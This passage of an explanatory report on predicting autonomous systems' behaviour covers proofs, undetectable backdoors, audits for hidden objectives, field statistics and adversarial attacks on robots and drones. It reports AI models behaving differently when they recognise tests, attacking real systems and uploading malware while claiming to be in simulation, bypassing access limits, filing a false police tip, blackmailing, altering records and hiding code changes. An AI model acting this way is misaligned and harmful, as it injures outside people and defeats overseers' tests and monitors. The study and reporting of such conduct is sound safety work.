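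The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But the tool solved only 123 of 200 queries about the vision transformers, which had only about 70,000 parameters and share their basic architecture with language models. Another tool, ACT, returned a proof for all 200. I am cautious about that result because ACT gave ten answers elsewhere that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the competition doesn't yet require proofs that others can check.

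A network's size is also a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. In one set of queries about cameras on indoor robots, the best tools solved 99 out of 100, but the camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set required a small classifier of about 4,000 parameters to label every point in a region around a sentence correctly, with each region based on rewordings of that sentence. The leading tools proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to 662. For road-sign classifiers with weights restricted to +1 and −1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 queries, and no tool proved any of the properties.

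The proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but real hardware rounds them, so an input close to the decision boundary may get one label in the proof and another on the robot.

A tool might prove that small changes in brightness can't make the patrol robot classify a particular image of a red light as "amber". That predicts its behaviour on a vast number of unseen images. The proof doesn't cover a raincoat that looks like a red light, unless someone can describe "images of raincoats" as a set of pixel values. It also doesn't cover the robot's memory of earlier lights, unless the query includes that part of the system.

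### Undetectable backdoors

So far the weights have come from an honest training process. A dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the model's output at will. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a customer who pays someone else to train a model can detect a backdoor in it. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the seller could then charge applicants to tell them which few digits of their application to change so that the bank always approves it.

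The black-box result applies to any model. It relies on digital signatures, a cryptographic method in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The seller adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output. Otherwise the original model does. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm that can only query the original and altered models will find an input on which they differ.

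The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing some triggering inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

This construction is somewhat stronger than the term "black-box" suggests. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the signature check, which isn't hidden, but they still can't find an input that triggers it. The patrol robot's hashed light sequence poses the same problem for a forecaster, except that the forecaster could try all million sequences, whereas there are too many possible signatures to try.

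The white-box result is stronger but applies much more narrowly. Even when the customer sees the full network and all the training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer of weights at random, passes the results through cosines and trains only the output layer. A dishonest seller draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal, but in which the weights cluster around evenly spaced values along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which flips its sign and so flips the classification.

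This proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. A second construction, for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, is hard. That assumption is based on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network.

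All of these assumptions are unproved, and all would be false if P = NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis contradicts none of them, because they require only that every attack takes more than polynomial time. They differ in how far the best known attacks are from polynomial time. Planted clique already had an algorithm that takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, far fewer than an exponential number. AI has settled several old questions about computational hardness this year, so it seems wise to treat the theorem as conditional and to be a little less confident in its assumptions than in 2022.

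The white-box result also implies that no efficient tool can certify the robustness of every honestly trained robust network without ever certifying a network that isn't robust. Such a tool would reject the backdoored networks, because every input to them has a nearby input with a different label. It would therefore distinguish them from the honest networks, which the theorem rules out. A slower tool that checks every case could still find the backdoor.

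The white-box proofs don't show that a backdoor in a network like the robot's is undetectable, because they don't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this part of their work as a proof of concept. The white-box backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can subtract the original from the altered input to get the key.

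Whether a defender can learn to recognise a backdoor's triggers can depend on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on such examples teaches the model to recognise the triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to obtain their own recogniser. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the rules that the attacker could install. When Kaneko based the rule on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

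However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide them, and a forecaster facing a captured robot may have none.

### Audits with and without the weights

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective deliberately trained into a language model. The training first taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about.

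Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and looking at its internal activity.

This was a success for prediction as well as explanation. Someone who knows that the model does whatever it believes reward models prefer can predict how it will respond to a flaw it has never had the chance to exploit, which they could not do from a list of odd replies alone.

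But the audit is weak evidence that the weights in particular mattered. Only four teams took part, and the three that succeeded had the training data as well as the weights. An adversary who captures a robot will usually have only the weights.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the target model, so they required only the ability to run it. Models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour were harder for the agent to audit than models trained on synthetic documents, and further training against confession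 made them harder still.

On this evidence, white-box tools do not reliably beat black-box ones. I don't think the two studies conflict, because a general tendency such as deference will show up in many conversations if the prompts are varied enough. The patrol robot's exception appears for only one sequence in a million, so varied prompting would probably miss it.

### Estimating rare outputs

Between a proof that something never happens and a test that fails to find it lies a third option, which is to estimate how likely it is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, defines the task as estimating

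Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], with *x* drawn from a distribution *D*

where *M* is the model and *C* is a test that equals 1 when the output has the property of interest. With *n* random samples, an analyst can estimate probabilities larger than about 1/*n*. Below that, the samples will almost always contain no cases at all, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ looks the same as one of 10⁻²⁰.

One way round this is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the behaviour is more common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose an analyst has some clue from the weights about which colours the patrol robot responds to, and picks the right colour half the time at each of the six positions. The full sequence then turns up on average once in 64 attempts instead of once in a million. Uniform sampling would pick each colour with probability 1/10, so each success is given a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶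 = 0.000064. The estimate averages 0.000064/64, which is the correct one in a million, and a few thousand attempts are enough to get close to it.

A second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. The analyst records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often they should reach the level that produces the rare output. In the 2024 study, the task was to estimate how often small language models would output a particular token (a word or part of a word). Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both outperformed plain sampling.

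*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into stages. If an input has a one in ten chance of reaching the first score level, and a one in ten chance of reaching each later level once it has reached the one before, its chance of reaching the sixth level is one in a million. The analyst can estimate each stage's probability from a modest number of samples. The paper also proposes a new way to score such estimates, because the true values span many orders of magnitude and an underestimate can hide a real failure.

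These methods predict how often a behaviour occurs under a stated distribution of inputs, but an opponent doesn't draw inputs from that distribution. The methods also work only if the rare behaviour leaves some trace in ordinary operation. If the robot's network responds a little more strongly when three of the six lights are right, the analyst can search for the full pattern by changing the lights to increase that response. If the robot compares hashes, five correct lights look no different from none, and the internal values recorded on ordinary nights give no sign of what happens when the sixth is also right.

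### Reading individual neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network represent and how they combine. They started with individual neurons, but these seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The researchers hoped that each feature would have a single meaning.

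Several results from 2026 suggest that this move was less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a language model's computations takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. They used this to trace which neurons cause a given output. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimating that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from November, similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

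This helps anyone holding a set of weights, because they can inspect the neurons directly, whereas an autoencoder takes further training. But most of this work explains behaviour that someone has already seen. An analyst tracing a circuit starts with an output and works backwards to the neurons responsible. In the three-neuron network, an analyst who had seen the robot accept a light at 3 could trace the decision to *h*₁, the only active neuron. The analyst might then wrongly expect the robot to accept a light at 5 as well, because the other two neurons affect the decision only for inputs the analyst hasn't looked at.

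An explanation becomes a prediction when it implies something about a new input and someone tests it. If an analyst found a neuron in the robot that was inactive on every recorded patrol but strongly connected to the command to halt, they could work backwards through the weights to look for lights that would activate it, then show the robot those lights and see whether it halts. Cammarata's estimate makes such a search more promising than it looked a few years ago. But by that estimate, roughly one neuron in ten still has no single main function, and a rare exception to the robot's usual behaviour requires very few neurons.

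## Predicting behaviour from field observation

Someone who watches the patrol robot at work sees the combined effect of its software, sensors and motors, the weather, and everyone else at the depot, without having to know in advance which of these matter. This includes the effect of the condensation that forms on the lens at four in the morning, which a complete account of every neuron in the robot's camera network would leave out. But the observer sees only the situations that happen to come up.

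### What the code leaves out

The F-22 fighters whose computers shut down at the international date line had a fault that testing missed and ordinary use revealed. Because the fault lay in how the software handled the date line, a reader of the code could in principle have found it, but only by thinking to check what happened there. The pilots found it by flying across. (The details are thinly documented. Scharre relies on remarks that a retired Air Force general made on CNN in 2007.)

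All eight aircraft failed at the same place, so the engineers learned little more from eight crossings than they would have from one. Scharre points out that a software flaw in one unit probably exists in every identical unit, so a large fleet can provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Other failures depend on conditions outside the code. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze in bad weather over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. By Scharre's account the fault was rare but minor, and the aircraft was still flying normally. But the pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, made a series of errors and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board. Someone who had read the autopilot's code could have predicted that it would hand over control, but not that the sensors would freeze that night or how the pilots would respond.

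Other people's behaviour also affects the results. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash counts by type and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had 95 percent fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, but only 41 percent fewer front-to-rear ones, a figure nobody could have worked out from the cars' software alone. The counts include every crash regardless of fault, and part of the difference may be that a car can do little about the driver behind it.

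### What 1,000 quiet patrols establish

Suppose the patrol robot completes 1,000 patrols without a failure. Let *p* be the probability that it fails on any one patrol, and assume that *p* stays the same and that the patrols are independent. The chance of *n* patrols in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5 percent and take logarithms:

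(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a robot that completes 1,000 patrols without a failure has a failure rate of at most 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were any higher, the robot would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing all 1,000 patrols without a failure.

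At one patrol a night, 1,000 patrols take nearly three years, and a failure rate of 0.3 percent still allows about one failure a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million patrols without a failure, or about 8,200 years. A thousand robots could do it in a little over eight years, but only if their failures were independent, unlike those of the F-22s.

The number *n* is also easy to overstate. If engineers replaced the software after patrol 900, only the last 100 patrols are direct evidence about the current version, and the bound rises to 3 percent. A patrol should count only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the robot misses an intruder whom nobody else sees, its log looks the same as if there had been no intruder.

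### From 275 million miles to Waymo

The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, then *n* failure-free miles establish that reliability with confidence

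*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ

With *C* at 95 percent and a failure rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do kill people at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 percent means driving until there have been about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before they release a car. Safer cars are even harder to test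 this way, because there are fewer failures to count.

A 2016 post on the blog Driverless Future objects that the benchmark should be fatal crashes, not deaths, because one crash can kill several people. In the figures it uses, 32,166 fatal crashes killed 35,091 people, so the correction would raise the required distance by about 9 percent, which does not change the conclusion.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, about 200 times as far and almost exactly the distance the 2016 calculation called for. This still leaves the question about deaths open, because the calculation requires that none occur and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant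 comparison.

For serious injuries the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That is 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. In three of the five areas there were none at all, so the rule of three applies directly:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles (3/*n*) | Human rate per million miles |
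| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the cars are clearly safer than human drivers by this measure. In Austin they only just pass. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles without a serious crash would not be very surprising even if the cars were no safer than people, although their record elsewhere makes it likely that they are safer.

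Outside researchers have reached a similar result with fewer miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counts only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers.

All this is good evidence about those streets, but forecasting behaviour in other conditions requires further assumptions. Waymo pools miles from many software releases because splitting them by release would leave too few for each comparison. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities see little snow, so these data provide almost no direct evidence of how the newest release would handle a blizzard. Engineers call the range of conditions for which they built a system its design domain. Larwood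 and colleagues describe validating that domain as an open research question, and note that a system may have difficulty detecting that it has reached the edge of its domain.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but still finds it useful to work out what the evidence would establish if it were true, since some safety claims fail even then. The contributor thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, because nobody develops a car without taking many precautions first.

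Field observation sometimes adds almost nothing to a prediction. Suppose a guard thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the patrol robot has a hidden exception for one of the million light sequences. The guard shows it 1,000 different random sequences, and it ignores them all. A robot with an exception would pass this trial 99.9 percent of the time, and a robot without one would always pass, so the guard's estimate should fall only from 10 percent to 9.99 percent.

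### When an opponent picks the input

The failure rate in the rule of three is an average over the situations that the robot meets:

*p* = Σ *D*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

Here *D*(*x*) is the probability that the robot meets situation *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the probability that it fails when it does. A long record without failures is evidence that the sum is small, but the sum can be small even if the robot always fails in some very rare situation. If an opponent creates that situation, *D*(*x*) and *p* both become 1.

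If nobody flashed coloured lights at the patrol robot during those 1,000 patrols, *n* is zero for its response to them, so the 0.3 percent bound does not apply to that response.

The guard could do better by running a field trial. Trying all million sequences at 20 a day would take 50,000 days, or 137 years. After a year, the guard would have tried 7,300 and had a 0.73 percent chance of finding the one that works, while someone who already knows the sequence would succeed on the first attempt.

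Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers revealed they could remotely take control of the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. The miles those cars had driven in ordinary traffic were no evidence of how they would respond to hostile commands.

Learned systems have failures of this kind that nobody introduced deliberately. Scharre describes a study of image classifiers that recognised ordinary objects about as well as people did. The researchers also created images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, and the classifiers labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Such an image might never appear in years of normal use, so a perfect field record would not rule out the flaw.

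### Moore's limit on experiments

Choosing the inputs carefully helps, but there is a limit to what any experimenter can learn this way. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) considers machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the experimenter sees the outputs but not the states. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have produced the same results.

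Suppose an experimenter gives machine A *k* inputs. Machine B contains a copy of A and a counter, and it responds just as A does to the first *k* inputs but differently after that. The experiment can't distinguish A from B. Similarly, after 1,000 quiet patrols, an observer who knows nothing about the robot's insides can't rule out that its program counts patrols and makes it stand down on every patrol after the 1,000th.

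B needs extra states for its counter. If the experimenter knows that the machine has no more than a certain number of states, then B may be too large to be a candidate. Only finitely many different machines remain, and a long enough experiment can tell them apart. (Moore also assumed that the machine can get from any state to any other. Otherwise an early input might permanently close off part of its behaviour before the experimenter had seen it.)

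The limit on the number of states has to come from something other than watching the machine, such as the size of its memory, and for a real robot that limit is far too large to be useful. Even a small number of states may not help much. A program that recognises one sequence of six lights needs only seven states, one for each number of correct lights so far, from none to six, but the experimenter may have to try a million sequences to find the right one. Moore used a similar example, a machine like a combination lock, to show that identifying even a small machine can take exponentially many steps.

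### Systems that recognise a test

Field trials and laboratory tests are useful for forecasting only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. If the system can detect signs of a test, those signs are inputs that may change its behaviour. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced exhaust pollution during the test.

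Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to distinguish tests from real use, but language models can do this without anyone having written a rule for it. In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting in scenarios that tempted it to do harm. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This is a correlation, because whatever led Claude to its conclusion may also have affected its behaviour directly, but it is a good reason to suspect that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

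However, a September 2026 assessment by Anthropic describes four cases from that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

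Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. After a closer look, it decided that its claims were too strong to rest only on what the models said they believed. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

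The reruns also cast doubt on a more encouraging case. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on attacking. Anthropic could do these reruns because it had the model and the full record, whereas an observer in the field sees one outcome and can't find out how typical it was.

In a simulated replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30 percent implies for real systems.

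A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it expects no real consequences, so a forecaster can't adjust every test result in the same direction. Improvement on one test is also limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. A 2026 follow-up to the earlier experiments, on Anthropic's alignment blog, mentions substantial progress on the original scenarios, in which models had resorted to blackmail, but also presents case studies of other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

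### Forecasts from past use

Building a test from past events can make it more realistic. OpenAI's production evaluations start with past conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed. A new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and graders count the undesirable replies. Because real users wrote the messages, they contain fewer artificial details that might lead the model to treat the exercise as a test.

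By the rule of three, graders who find no case of a behaviour in 100,000 replies can put its rate below about 3 in 100,000. A service that handles 100 million such conversations a day could still have up to about 3,000 cases daily. The past conversations also contain the older model's replies and the requests people thought worth making to it, so they include few examples of the new things people ask more capable models to do.

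Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These simulations give some indication about deaths before they happen. But every crash in the set resulted from mistakes that people made, so the set can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

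Replaying past use doesn't help anticipate an opponent either, unless the opponent has already tried the same thing. For example, the patrol robot's old camera footage is no use if nobody has ever shown the robot the right six lights.

### What Anthropic learned from real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups its models' unintended actions into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

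IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic reports that the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects, and considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents.

Anthropic has Claude's weights and training data and runs extensive tests before each release, so no outsider is likely to have better access. It still found out about these actions by examining what the models had done on real sites. It learned of the hacking incidents the same way, and concedes that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour that severe. In those incidents, a configuration error produced an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no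 solution within the permitted systems, a combination Anthropic's tests had never included.

To find such cases, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring methods, which examines a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. A failure that nobody recognises counts as an uneventful trial, as in the patrol robot's log.

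Outside testers have since provided something closer to a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate is probably between about 11 and 35 percent. That range applies to this model on this exercise without its safeguards, conditions very different from ordinary use.

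Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents more accidents of the same kind, but the company's own tests will produce less evidence of how its models behave on real websites. Anthropic will depend more on test environments that a model may recognise as simulations, and on what happens after release.

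## What an adversary can learn by watching and querying

An adversary with neither code nor weights can still study an autonomous system from outside, as a safety tester does. The adversary's task is easier because it needs only one failure it can reproduce on demand, while the tester needs a great many trials to show that failures are rare.

### Watching, provoking and querying

Passive watching means observing a system without interfering. Someone on a hill above the depot sees the patrol robot make one round a night and gradually learns its route, its timing and how long each stretch of fence goes unvisited. The robot's owners will probably never find out. If a maintenance crew happens to flash the six lights within view, the watcher learns the whole sequence at once.

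An adversary can also provoke the system in the field, for instance by rattling the fence or flashing a lamp. This lets the adversary choose the inputs, but only a few, and each may leave evidence. The robot films its surroundings, so it can record the flashes even if the adversary hides and works the lamp by remote control.

Querying means sending inputs through an interface and reading the answers, as customers of online AI services do. If the maker put an online demonstration of the robot's control software on its website, and it answered ten queries a second, anyone could try all million sequences in about 28 hours. The maker could log every query, but might not recognise the pattern if the queries came from many accounts.

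| Method | Who chooses the inputs | How many inputs | Risk of being noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive watching | Mostly chance | Whatever happens in view | Low |
| Provoking | The adversary | A few a day | High, since each attempt happens in front of the system |
| Querying | The adversary | Thousands to millions | Depends on how closely the owner examines the logs |

Many robots and drones offer no interface for queries, so their opponents have to watch, provoke or build an imitation.

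### Behavioural hacking

Scharre uses the term "behavioural hacking" for exploiting a system's predictable behaviour to trick it into acting a certain way. It differs from ordinary hacking, which involves breaking into the system, and from spoofing, which involves sending it false data. Suppose the patrol robot always stops to film anything that moves. An intruder could let a dog loose at the north fence and climb over the south one while the robot films the dog, as its designers intended.

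Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, alleging that he placed large orders he never meant to complete and that other firms' trading programs reacted to them. Such a scheme requires knowing how the programs tend to respond, but not having their code. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. An American regulator held him significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to it, while independent researchers point to a combination of causes.

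The idea has also attracted military interest. In 2019 a Pentagon official told a conference, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform" (Breaking Defense, 2019). The methods discussed included hacking, jamming and deception, so the programme was broader than behavioural hacking.

### A program that learns when to break in

In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) measured how much an intruder gains by watching a team of patrol robots. In their simulations, the intruder wins by spending 30, 90 or 180 seconds at a location without a robot arriving. It gets one attempt and must finish within 5 minutes, 20 minutes or an hour.

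Their adversary is a small neural network that starts each scenario with random weights. At every moment it receives the robots' positions and the time since each location's last visit. It can learn whether a break-in would have worked without attempting one. If the break-in requires 90 seconds alone at a doorway, it waits 90 seconds, checks whether a robot came, and adds the result to its training data. It watches for at least half the available time, then prepares to attack once its estimated chance of still finding an opening in time drops below 99.9 percent.

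Ward and colleagues compared it with four other adversaries. One attacks at a random time and place, another enters the first location it sees a robot leave, and the third is their own earlier learning program. The fourth has full knowledge of the patrol program and can foresee whether an attack will succeed. They tested all five on simulated patrols by teams of 1 to 12 robots, using four patrol strategies on three maps.

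| Adversary | Success within 5 minutes | Within 20 minutes | Within 1 hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Follows a departing robot | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Earlier learning program | 47% | 51% | 56% |
| New learning program | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| Full knowledge | 94% | 96% | 97% |

An hour of watching raised the success rate from about half to three quarters. These averages include many weak patrols, such as those by a single robot, against which random attacks succeeded 82 percent of the time. Against 12 robots, random attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time, the new program 44 percent and an adversary with full knowledge 89 percent. The 89 percent is an upper limit on the success rate an adversary could achieve with the code, because the full-knowledge adversary could also foresee the robots' future random choices.

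The new program did best against robots that wandered at random, beating them 74 percent of the time, because they left large areas unvisited for long periods. The best strategy, in which robots bid for locations to visit, was more efficient and left fewer openings, so the program beat it 64 percent of the time. But watching the robots raised the success rate more against the bidding strategy, by 22 percentage points over attacking at random, compared with 14 against the wandering robots.

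The researchers also recorded three real robots patrolling an office at random and fed 25 recordings of 20 minutes each to the same programs. For a 90-second break-in, the new program succeeded on 21 recordings and random timing on 18. Ward and colleagues rightly draw no strong conclusion from so few recordings.

These results all assume that the intruder can see every robot all the time and appear anywhere without being detected. That might describe a corrupt employee with access to the cameras, but a stranger at the fence would see much less and learn more slowly. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2014) starts from a similar worst case, in which the adversary has watched long enough to learn the patrol scheme. It then calculates the probability that a robot will pass each segment of a perimeter during an intrusion. A patient watcher can learn these probabilities even when the robots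 turn round at random, but cannot predict the next turn.

### Surrogate models and transfer

A surrogate model imitates a target so that someone can study the surrogate instead. The adversary can read the surrogate's weights and test it millions of times without the target's owner knowing. The purpose is usually to find an adversarial input, which is one chosen to make the system err. An adversarial input transfers if it makes both the surrogate and the target err.

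The patrol robot's three-neuron network treats a light as amber if its colour value is between 2.5 and 3.5. Suppose an adversary trains a surrogate on photographs of lights, and the surrogate accepts values between 2.6 and 3.4. If the adversary tints an amber lamp to 3.45, the surrogate no longer recognises it but the robot still does. At 3.6, neither recognises it. The adversary doesn't know the robot's exact limits, but an input well past the surrogate's limit is probably past the robot's too.

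This works only if the two models have similar decision boundaries. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) reports that models trained for the same task often do, even when their designs differ, but also that inputs that fool a surrogate often fail on the target, perhaps because the models rely on different parts of an image. For example, two classifiers recognised the same picture of a snake, one mainly from its belly and the other from its head and tail. Altering only the belly might fool the first classifier but not the second.

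Attacks often transfer well between close relatives, such as a small and a large version of the same network design. An adversary who doesn't know the target's design may not have a close relative of it, so *Defense That Attacks* (2025) examines which surrogates produce attacks that work on many different targets. The best surrogates had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial inputs to make them harder to fool. Fooling such a model requires changing general features of the image, which other models also use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that attacks transfer better from robust models to ordinary ones than the other way round. Publishing a robust model may therefore help attackers as well as defenders.

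The most robust surrogate may not always be the best choice. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested surrogates from across a ranking of 68 defended image classifiers and adopted one of middling robustness as its default.

### FlyTrap

Most research on transfer uses digital images, in which the attacker can set every pixel. Fooling a flying drone with a printed pattern is harder because the distance, angle and light keep changing. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) did this with a pattern printed on an umbrella.

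Some drones can follow a person autonomously. A neural network draws a box around the person in each camera image, and the drone moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, because a smaller box normally means the person has walked away. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, printed umbrellas with patterns that made the network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella.

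The geometry is simple, because an object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance:

final distance = λ × *r* × starting distance

Here *r* is the size of the false box relative to the umbrella, and λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person. If the umbrella is as large as the person (λ = 1) and the false box is half the size of the umbrella (*r* = 0.5), a drone that starts 12 metres away moves to 6 metres away.

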